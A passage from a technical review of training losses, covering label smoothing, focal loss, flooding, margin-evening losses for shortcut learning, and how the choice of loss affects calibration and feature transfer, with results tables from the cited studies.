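| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The CIFAR-100 network in this table used α = 0.05. The similar results suggest that label smoothing improves calibration mostly by limiting the scale of the logits.

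In translation, label smoothing must change something besides the scale of the logits. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it raised a model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8, but worsened its perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, from 4.67 to 4.92. In their own experiments, they rescaled the logits of a model trained without smoothing, using many temperatures. Its BLEU score improved slightly but never reached that of the smoothed model, even though its cross-entropy was lower at every temperature.

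### Tighter clusters

Label smoothing also changes the network's internal features. The last layer computes each logit as x·w_k, where x is the list of features for an input and w_k is the list of weights for class k. Müller and colleagues treat w_k as a template for the class. The squared distance from the features to the template is

|x − w_k|² = x·x − 2x·w_k + w_k·w_k

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes. A high logit therefore means the features are close to that class's template, and equal logits mean they are equally far from the templates. Label smoothing favors features that are close to the right template and equally far from all the wrong ones.

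To see this in trained networks, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the features onto the plane through the three classes' templates. The training images of each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing, but smoothing made the clusters much tighter and placed them at the corners of a regular triangle. In one example, the classes were toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. Some poodle images lay nearer to the fish than others did when the network was trained without smoothing, and smoothing almost eliminated those differences.

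On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the clusters changed shape while accuracy stayed the same, so the arrangement of features can vary a good deal without affecting accuracy. Label smoothing also requires all wrong logits to be equal, which ordinary cross-entropy does not. That requirement would also produce tight clusters, so they aren't necessarily a result of weakening the pressure on logit scale.

### The dispute over distillation

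The lost differences may matter for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the teacher assigns a slightly higher probability of "fish" to one poodle image than to another, the student learns something the label alone doesn't contain.

Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing made networks worse teachers. On MNIST, a teacher trained without smoothing had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Only the first teacher used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so the difference may not be due to smoothing alone. On CIFAR-10, though, students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes did worse, than students trained directly on smoothed labels, while students of unsmoothed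 teachers did better than both.

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues found the opposite on larger datasets. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and ResNets are a standard family of image networks, numbered by how many layers they have.

| Dataset | Teacher smoothed? | Teacher accuracy | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-50 student |
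|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 76.06% | 71.43% | 76.33% |
| ImageNet | yes | 76.13% | 71.82% | 77.05% |
| CUB | no | 79.93% | 77.12% | 80.91% |
| CUB | yes | 81.50% | 78.38% | 82.36% |

On CUB, the students' gains may reflect a better teacher. On ImageNet, the two teachers were almost equally accurate, so the gains there need another explanation. Shen and colleagues agree that smoothing removes information about how images in a class differ, but argue that this matters mainly for dissimilar classes, such as poodles and fish, which a student can easily tell apart anyway. For similar classes, such as the two kinds of poodle, the tighter clusters overlap less, which helps the student.

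The studies also handled temperature differently. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues divided the unsmoothed teacher's logits by constants from 1 to 16, which brings out the differences among the wrong classes, but did not scale the smoothed teacher's logits. Shen and colleagues did not scale either teacher's logits. An unsmoothed teacher is nearly certain about its training images, so without scaling it passes on little information about the wrong classes. Both results could therefore be right in their own settings, and neither supports a general rule about smoothed teachers.

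Shen and colleagues also found limits to the accuracy gains from smoothing. The average gain shrank from 0.88 points with 100 ImageNet classes to 0.16 points with all 1,000. Smoothing usually lowered accuracy on datasets where a few classes have most of the examples. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, for instance, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.0% to 40.0%.

### Worse at knowing when to abstain

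A classifier can often refuse to answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This works only if its mistakes tend to have lower confidence than its correct answers. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ImageNet and on street scenes, varying only the smoothing strength α. Label smoothing consistently made confidence worse at separating mistakes from correct answers, even where it slightly improved accuracy, and stronger smoothing had a larger effect. To keep their error rate on the images they answered at 1%, the ImageNet classifiers trained with smoothing had to reject nearly every image.

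The cause is visible in the gradient. If t_k is the ordinary target, 1 or 0, the gradient with label smoothing is

(p_k − t_k) + α(t_k − 1/K)

Smoothing adds the second term. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, this term for the class with the highest logit is 0.09 if that class is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down when the prediction is correct and slightly up when it is wrong, which brings the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions closer together.

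Label smoothing turns a true probability π into (1 − α)π + α/K, which rises with π, so a network that matched the smoothed probabilities exactly on every input would still rank its predictions in the right order. In practice smoothing damages this ranking, which Xia and colleagues attribute to networks fitting some inputs better than others. Normalizing the logits of each input after training largely restored the ranking.

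Calibration error can improve while this ranking gets worse, so a study that measured only accuracy and calibration error would have missed this drawback of label smoothing.

### Label smoothing in language models

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions worsened calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the training data. The paper considered label smoothing as a remedy.

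Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tried this remedy on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on three sets of instructions, with α at 0 or 0.1, and tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing lowered the calibration error in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. These are the results on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, after fine-tuning on one of the instruction sets:

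| Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | Calibration error, no smoothing | Calibration error, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

(Elsewhere in the results, the figures for two different models on one test are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.)

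Smoothing helped less in smaller versions of Llama3, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the small number of features that feed into the last layer. With few features and weights of limited size, the logits can't differ enough to put nearly all the probability on one token out of a large vocabulary. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, so smoothing has little to correct. This argument limits what a network can represent, but it doesn't prove that the trained models came close to the limit. Gemma2-2B, another small model with a large vocabulary, improved the most of the three in the table. They attribute this to a cap that the model applies to its logits.

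Label smoothing can also take more memory. Efficient software for ordinary cross-entropy avoids storing the logits of all the wrong tokens, but smoothing needs their sum. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, the standard software used about 28 gigabytes to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients, while custom code by Huang, Lu and Zeng used about 1.2 gigabytes.

### Focal loss keeps the reward but shrinks it

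Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in images. If p is the probability of the right class, it is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. At p = 0.9, cross-entropy is 0.105, and focal loss is 0.0105 for γ = 1, 0.00105 for γ = 2 and 0.000105 for γ = 3.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, derive the effect on training. The gradient of focal loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

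g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

This factor is above 1 when p is low and below 1 when p is high, so focal loss pushes harder on difficult examples and much less on easy ones:

| Probability of the right class | Push on the right logit, cross-entropy | Push on the right logit, focal loss with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00000004 |

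The push never reaches zero or reverses. Both (1 − p)^γ and −log p fall as p rises, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. On separable data, the minimum therefore still lies at infinity. In a two-class problem with a large margin m, both 1 − p and −log p are close to exp(−m), and focal loss is close to

exp(−(γ + 1)m)

This tail is steeper but still exponential, so for a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent approaches the same max-margin direction as with cross-entropy.

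Focal loss increases the margin far more slowly than cross-entropy does. For one example whose margin equals a single weight, trained with steps of size 1, the margin after a million steps is about 13.8 under cross-entropy and 4.1 under focal loss with γ = 3. Focal loss would need about 6 × 10²² steps to reach 13.8. Weight decay makes the difference permanent. In the earlier example with a penalty of λ = 0.001, the margin settles at about 5.2 under cross-entropy, with confidence 0.995, and at about 1.8 under focal loss, with confidence 0.85.

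Mukhoti and colleagues saw this pattern in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Its last-layer weights were at first larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, when the cross-entropy network was also becoming miscalibrated.

They also explain focal loss as a reward for uncertainty. If H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, then

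focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γH

The inequality holds but is loose. With two classes and γ = 3, the right-hand side is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.63, while focal loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1. A loss equal to the right-hand side would give the logits a finite optimum, as label smoothing does, but focal loss does not. The bound is therefore a poor guide to where training would eventually end.

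On CIFAR-10, focal loss with γ = 3 gave the following results:

| Network | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal loss | Calibration error, cross-entropy | Calibration error, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.95% | 5.25% | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| ResNet-110 | 4.89% | 5.08% | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.86% | 4.13% | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| DenseNet | 5.00% | 5.33% | 0.045 | 0.013 |

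After temperature scaling, calibration error fell to between 0.009 and 0.014 for the cross-entropy networks and to between 0.010 and 0.014 for the focal-loss networks. On this dataset, then, focal loss improved calibration no more than rescaling the logits of a cross-entropy network did, and it slightly raised test error for all four networks. On CIFAR-100, focal loss still gave better calibration after temperature scaling, and it lowered test error for three of the four networks.

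### Two errors that can cancel

In the earlier example of inputs that belong to class A 70% of the time, a classifier minimizes expected focal loss by reporting about 0.62 for γ = 1 and 0.56 for γ = 3, instead of 0.7. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a classifier minimizing expected focal loss still predicts the most likely class, but is underconfident whenever its confidence is strictly between 0.5 and 1. It can also be overconfident when there are many classes and none is clearly the most likely.

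They give a formula that recovers the true probabilities. Divide each reported probability v by g(v, γ), then rescale the results to sum to one. This turns a report of 0.56 back into about 0.7 without changing the predicted class. (Label smoothing also shifts the best report, from 0.7 to 0.68 with two classes and α = 0.1.)

A loss that is minimized by the wrong probabilities can still improve calibration, because its pull towards underconfidence offsets the overconfidence of a network that has memorized its training labels. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the network and the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, the focal loss γ with the lowest calibration error was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. With a tenth of the data, the best γ for the largest network rose to 3. Networks that could memorize their data more easily therefore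 needed a stronger pull towards underconfidence. In further tests on 30 datasets, cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss on most of them.

Weakening the pressure too much can make a model underconfident. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, focal loss did this to a model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, raising its calibration error from 0.074 to 0.161. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning*, Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022) point out that if a hospital's system sends every prediction below 95% confidence to a doctor, lowering confidence in correct predictions gives doctors more to check.

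### Setting the limit directly

Other methods let the designer choose where the pressure stops. Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022), in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, describe a margin-based version of label smoothing that adds this penalty to the cross-entropy of each example:

λ Σ_j max(0, z_max − z_j − m)

Here z_max is the highest logit, m is the largest gap the designer wants, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for gaps below m, so training proceeds as usual until they reach m. Within that limit, wrong logits can also differ from one another, whereas ordinary label smoothing pulls them together. Liu and colleagues also adjust λ separately for each class during training, since some classes are harder or rarer than others.

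Flooding, which Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, limits the average loss instead. If J is the training loss and b is a small constant, the network minimizes

|J − b| + b

While the loss J is above the threshold b, training is unchanged. When J falls below b, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss, so J hovers around b. In practice, software applies the rule to each batch of examples.

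The network can still classify every training example correctly. In a two-class problem, the average loss is 0.05 if every example has a margin of about 3. Flooding also allows unequal margins. If half the examples had a margin of 8 and the other half a margin of about 2.3, the average loss would be the same.

Ishida and colleagues chose the flood level b by accuracy on held-out data. The chosen level often left training error at zero, so limiting the loss helped without reducing training accuracy. On artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped, flooding raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6% in one task and from 78.5% to 85.8% in another. Early stopping could also provide some of this benefit, since the gains shrank to 2.8 and 1.2 points when they kept the best epoch of each run.

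On ordinary images, the effect was smaller and less consistent. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.1% to 89.6% when training included altered copies of the images and a falling learning rate, but fell from 75.4% to 75.3% without them. The candidate levels included zero, which means no flooding, so the procedure could usually avoid a harmful level.

### What a change in the loss can reveal

Comparisons between losses test only the pressure that the new loss removes. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing still rewards wider logit gaps until they reach 9.1. Unchanged accuracy on ImageNet is evidence that larger gaps were unnecessary, but it doesn't test the pressure that widens gaps up to 9.1.

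Even a small change to a loss usually has several effects, because every weight depends on the same gradient. Focal loss reduces the gradient from confident examples and increases it from difficult ones, so it changes both which examples shape the features and how large the logits become. Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, argue that it also makes the loss surface less curved, and suggest that lower curvature may improve calibration. Flooding keeps the weights moving after they would otherwise have nearly settled. Ishida and colleagues found that the test loss became flatter around the weights during this extra movement, and suggest this may explain the better accuracy.

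Temperature scaling is a useful control because it changes only the scale of the logits. If rescaling an ordinary network reproduces the benefit of a new loss, scale is enough to explain that benefit. Rescaling did reproduce focal loss's calibration benefit on CIFAR-10, but Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether CIFAR-10 networks were less certain about unfamiliar images, in this case photographs of house numbers, than about CIFAR-10 images. Given one image of each kind, a ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy was more uncertain about the house number 62% of the time, or 60% after temperature scaling. With focal loss the figure was 97%. For a wide ResNet, it was 97% with cross-entropy and 98% with focal loss. In the ResNet-110, at least, the two losses produced networks that differed in more than the scale of their logits, though the comparison doesn't show what else differed.

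Temperature scaling happens after training, so it can't be used to measure how the scale of the logits affects learning. Measuring that effect requires changing the scale during training while holding other things fixed, as Truong's experiment did. Replacing cross-entropy with label smoothing or focal loss doesn't isolate the effect of scale in this way.

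## Which features are used when several would do

Photographs of waterbirds usually show water. A network that uses only the background classifies most of these photographs correctly but fails on a duck in a field. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reviews its effects in computer vision, language processing and other areas. If the background adds information that the bird doesn't provide, using both lowers the expected loss, so it is unsurprising that networks use the background. It is harder to explain why trained networks often rely on a less reliable cue when another feature determines the label by itself, since that feature alone can bring cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

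### A large cue needs little weight

Suppose a linear classifier has ten training examples, with signs flipped as before so that w·x is the margin. A reliable feature equals 1 on every example. A cue equals 10 on nine examples and −10 on the tenth, where it points to the wrong class. The classifier can give those nine examples a margin of 1 with a weight of 1 on the reliable feature alone or 0.1 on the cue alone.

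The cue gets the tenth example wrong, but the classifier can use noise to correct this. Suppose each input also has 100 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, independent of the label. Giving each one a weight of 0.025, with the sign it has in the tenth example, raises that example's margin by 2.5. On the other examples the signs mostly cancel, and the margin changes by only about 0.25. With a weight of 0.15 on the cue, the ordinary examples have margins of about 1.5, and the tenth has −1.5 + 2.5 = 1. The weight vector has length about 0.29, compared with 1 for the reliable feature alone. On a new example with a misleading cue, however, the noise no longer matches the weights, and the margin is about −1.5.

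The shortest solution mixes the two features. Let the cue supply a share s of the margin on ordinary examples and the reliable feature the rest, so that each exception needs 2s from noise. With k exceptions and D noise coordinates, and ignoring interference between examples, the squared length of the weights is

(1 − s)² + s²/100 + 4ks²/D

This is lowest at s = 1/(1.01 + 4k/D). When there is one exception and 100 noise coordinates, the cue supplies 95% of the margin. Its share falls below half once there are more than about D/4 exceptions.

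### A theorem about max-margin classifiers

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The cue z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The input has d coordinates:

x = (Bz, y, δ)

Here B is the size of the cue, and δ consists of d − 2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The second coordinate always reveals the label, so the data are separable.

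Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the max-margin direction, as explained earlier, so Puli and colleagues analyzed the max-margin classifier. Let w_z and w_y be its weights on the cue and the reliable feature, and let k of the n training examples be exceptions, where the cue is wrong. For large enough n, the theorem requires

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), and B > C₂ √(d/k)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Under these conditions, Bw_z is greater than w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), so the cue affects the margin more than the reliable feature does. On new exceptions the two pull in opposite directions and the cue wins on average, which leaves accuracy there at 50% or less.

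The proof shows that a classifier using the cue and noise can have a smaller weight norm than any classifier that relies more on the reliable feature. Noise weights fitted to the exceptions raise those examples' margins in proportion to d, but disturb the other margins only in proportion to √d. The result can hold even with fewer weights than training examples, so it doesn't depend on overparameterization. However, the proof's constants put C₁ at about 5.6 million, so with fewer weights than examples, the guarantee requires over 100 million training examples even if only one is an exception.

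### What the simulation leaves open

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions and B = 10. The cue was right for 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The classifier reached full training accuracy and a training loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 epochs. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the cue was right, and about 30% when the cue was wrong.

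This is a clear case of shortcut learning, but the theorem doesn't cover it. With about 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, the theorem requires more than four billion dimensions. Constants in such proofs are often far too cautious, so this requirement alone is weak evidence. But with 100 exceptions and 298 noise coordinates, the estimate above gives the cue only 43% of the margin, and it ignores interference between examples, which makes the exceptions harder to fit with noise. The max-margin classifier therefore probably relies more on the reliable feature than on the cue.

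The model may also rely on the cue because it learns the cue faster. In the first step of gradient descent from zero, the cue's contribution to the margin grows about 80 times as fast as the reliable feature's. The cue is ten times as large, so its weight gets ten times the gradient and each unit of weight has ten times the effect. Together these would make the growth 100 times as fast, but the exceptions cancel a fifth of it. Because the boundary moves slowly once the loss is small, this early reliance on the cue can outlast any practical training run. The simulation shows that a model trained with cross-entropy can end up relying on the cue, but it doesn't establish that the max-margin limit is the reason.

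### Losses that even out the margins

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gives every example the same margin. One that relies on the cue tends to give ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are more examples than dimensions and every training margin is equal, then with probability 1 the classifier uses only the reliable feature. A classifier that used the cue could have equal margins only if the noise made up the same difference on every exception. This requires satisfying more equations than there are weights, which is almost never possible with random noise.

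They therefore tested four losses that fall as the margin m grows to a certain point and then rise again. One of them adds a penalty on the squared logit:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm²

One loss adds λm² to cross-entropy, where m is the margin. With λ = 0.1, it is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. Another replaces m² with log(1 + m²), which penalizes very large margins less. The "stitched" loss equals cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u, and for any larger margin m it computes cross-entropy at 2u − m instead. The "damped" loss multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then computes cross-entropy. Label smoothing is also lowest at a particular logit gap, but Puli and colleagues designed these losses specifically to even out margins. In the linear simulation, the modified losses brought test accuracy to about 100%.

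They then tested the losses on three standard datasets. Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the cue is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is mentions of demographic groups. Researchers divide such data into groups by label and cue, and report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. These groups can be a tiny share of the training data. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 Waterbirds images, and 1,387 blond men among 162,770 CelebA images.

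| Training loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Squared penalty | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.4% |
| Damped | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| Stitched | 75.9% | 81.1% | 67.8% |

Every modified loss beat cross-entropy on every dataset. But each figure is an average over only two random seeds, and the standard deviation for cross-entropy on CelebA was 9.4 points, about as large as the gains. The CelebA test set also has only 180 blond men, which adds a standard error of about three points.

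Puli and colleagues chose the training settings for these results using group labels in the validation data. When they chose settings without them, cross-entropy fell to 57.5% on CelebA, while the modified losses scored 70.3% to 76.7%. The modified losses, unlike plain cross-entropy, also had settings tuned separately for each class. Blond hair and waterbirds are the rarer classes, so some of the improvement may come from treating rare classes differently rather than from evening out margins.

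Tuning only the learning rate and weight decay changed cross-entropy's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Cross-entropy exceeded 60% with only two of the eight combinations, while every modified loss exceeded 70% with all eight. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and high weight decay together keep margins from growing, much as the modified losses do. In a version of the linear simulation, though, a very weak penalty on the weights raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it below what training reached with no penalty. Weight decay limits the margins, but it also favors whichever feature needs the least weight.

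Later results vary widely even for ordinary training. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports 72.6% on Waterbirds for the type of network Puli and colleagues used, which is close to their baseline, but 49.4% for a Vision Transformer. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which retrained only the last layer, ordinary training scored between 20% and 84% depending on the setup. A ten-point gain over one baseline may therefore not carry over to another.

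### Gradient starvation

The squared penalty came from an earlier explanation of shortcut learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for cross-entropy. Once the cue gives an example a margin of 5, the gradient from that example is about 75 times smaller than at a margin of zero, which leaves little for learning the example's other features.

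They showed this on points in a plane. When a straight line couldn't quite separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When the classes were shifted slightly so that a line could separate them, the network ignored one coordinate and put the boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and Adam didn't change this. They also proved that strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to another. The proof applies to very wide networks that behave like linear models, with two weakly linked features of unequal strength.

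Their experiments with the squared penalty are less informative about perfectly reliable features. On colored MNIST digits, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels in that dataset are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Color predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in training, so relying on color lowers the expected loss there. On CelebA, a version of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% over ten runs. Most of that gain would disappear if it were measured against the better-tuned baseline of Puli and colleagues, which reached 72.8%.

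Puli and colleagues argue that starvation can't explain their linear task. The starvation theorem assumes that different training examples are nearly perpendicular, but when two of their examples share a label and a cue, the cue alone adds 100 to their inner product. The failed assumption rules out the theorem as an explanation, but not the broader mechanism, since the gradient from examples the cue already classifies correctly shrinks in a linear model too. In that model, starvation can only delay learning of the reliable feature, because training eventually approaches the max-margin direction. The squared penalty still works on these data, as the equal-margin argument predicts. Both explanations could contribute to the same failure, since starvation concerns the path of training and the max-margin theorem concerns its limit.

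### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proposed that networks prefer simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible using that feature alone. In one of their datasets, a single threshold on one feature separates the two classes, while on many other "slab" features the classes alternate in bands. Every feature predicts the label perfectly. Scrambling 249 slab features at once didn't change the trained network's predictions, but scrambling the one simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

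The same happened with images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Even when the simple feature was only 95% predictive, fully connected networks still relied on it and reached about 95% test accuracy, while networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Training accuracy was 98% or higher, so the networks presumably memorized most of the examples where the simple feature was wrong, much as the linear classifier does through noise.

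Simplicity can't explain which feature networks use in the task that Puli and colleagues studied, because the cue and the reliable feature are both linear. The max-margin account has trouble explaining the slab results, because the networks learned a boundary close to the examples when one that used all the features would lie much further away. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a classifier can have a large margin measured in a network's internal features and a small one measured in its inputs, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other.

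Shah and colleagues proved that a one-hidden-layer network trained for a few steps on the hinge loss learns the simple feature and almost ignores a slab feature. The hinge loss doesn't reward margins above 1, so this kind of preference doesn't require cross-entropy's endless reward for larger margins. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. Without one, it is harder to say whether, for example, a background is simpler than a bird.

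### Size, reliability and the choice of loss

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They made a feature more available by enlarging it. Networks with ReLU or tanh units then relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even when another feature was more predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias.

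That seems to conflict with the linear results of Puli and colleagues, but the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, even the more predictive feature matched the label only 90% of the time, so the classes overlapped and the loss was lowest at finite weights. Making a feature ten times larger then only divides its best weight by ten, whereas on separable data the length of the weight vector can determine which features are used.

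Hermann and colleagues also found that shrinking the background in Waterbirds images, or removing its color, made a network better at recognizing birds against the wrong background. Availability therefore affects which features networks use in realistic images, whatever role the max-margin limit plays.

A more direct challenge comes from Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, who argue that the max-margin bias is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They study linear networks trained with squared error on clusters of examples, most of which agree with the cue. If the clusters' average inputs are perpendicular, the weight in the direction of a cluster's average is

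πμ / (v + πμ²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is the length of its average input, and v is the average variance within clusters. With μ = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. Squared error therefore also favors the majority pattern when examples within a cluster vary a lot. Lim and colleagues prove that as the squared penalty grows stronger, the boundary under cross-entropy approaches the one under squared error, so the penalty can't remove this preference.

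On the linear data of Puli and colleagues, squared error would work perfectly when there are more examples than dimensions, because the reliable feature has the same size on every example and so can match every target exactly. No linear classifier can match every target exactly on the clusters that Lim and colleagues study. Evening out the margins removes the dependence on the cue only if some reliable feature can produce equal margins. This condition is hard to meet with photographs, and labeling errors may make it impossible. Puli and colleagues found CelebA images of blond people labeled as not blond.

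The optimizer can also change which feature a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) used cross-entropy to train networks on images of digits, each with a bright pixel whose position revealed the label. The network relied more on the digit when trained with stochastic gradient descent and more on the pixel when trained with Muon. When the pixel was made even brighter, the network trained with Muon became the better one at recognizing digits without the pixel. Both optimizers minimized the same loss function, so cross-entropy alone did not determine which feature the network used.

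## How well features serve other tasks under different losses

Engineers often reuse a network trained on one task for another, which researchers call transfer. A network trained on photographs of everyday objects can supply the features for a classifier of car models or chest X-rays. The simplest method is to freeze the network, discard its last layer and train a new linear classifier on the features that fed into that layer. This works only if the features still contain details that the original task didn't need, and two networks with the same accuracy on that task can differ greatly in how much of this detail they keep.

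### Nine losses on ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each loss. Three of the losses were plain softmax cross-entropy, label smoothing and squared error on the logits. A fourth, sigmoid cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Four more keep softmax cross-entropy but add dropout to the last features, extra weight decay on the last layer, a penalty on the squared logits, or a step that rescales the logits to a fixed length. The ninth, cosine softmax, computes each logit from the angle between the features and the class's weights.

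They tuned each loss on held-out images, then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on eight other datasets. The table gives results for three of these, the average accuracy over all eight when the whole network was retrained, and class separation, which is explained below.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
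| Plain softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Logit normalization | 77.8% | 0.517 | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| Extra weight decay | 77.7% | 0.572 | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
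| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Plain cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses, although the difference from squared error was not statistically significant. Its frozen features were still the best on six of the eight datasets and tied for best on a seventh. ImageNet accuracy varied by only 0.9 points across the losses, while accuracy on Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, varied by 45 points.

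The ranking was similar for Inception v3, a different kind of network. Its accuracy on Cars was 64.4% with plain cross-entropy, 38.0% with cosine softmax and 18.8% with squared error. Plain cross-entropy also gave the best frozen features for detecting four of five conditions in a large set of chest X-rays, and tied for best on the fifth.

### Class separation

Kornblith and colleagues explain the results by how closely each network groups the images of a class. They define class separation as

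R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average distance between the features of two images in the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs of images. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as any others, and 1 if each class occupies a single point. On the training images, two images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two images in general under plain cross-entropy, but only about 15% as far apart under squared error.

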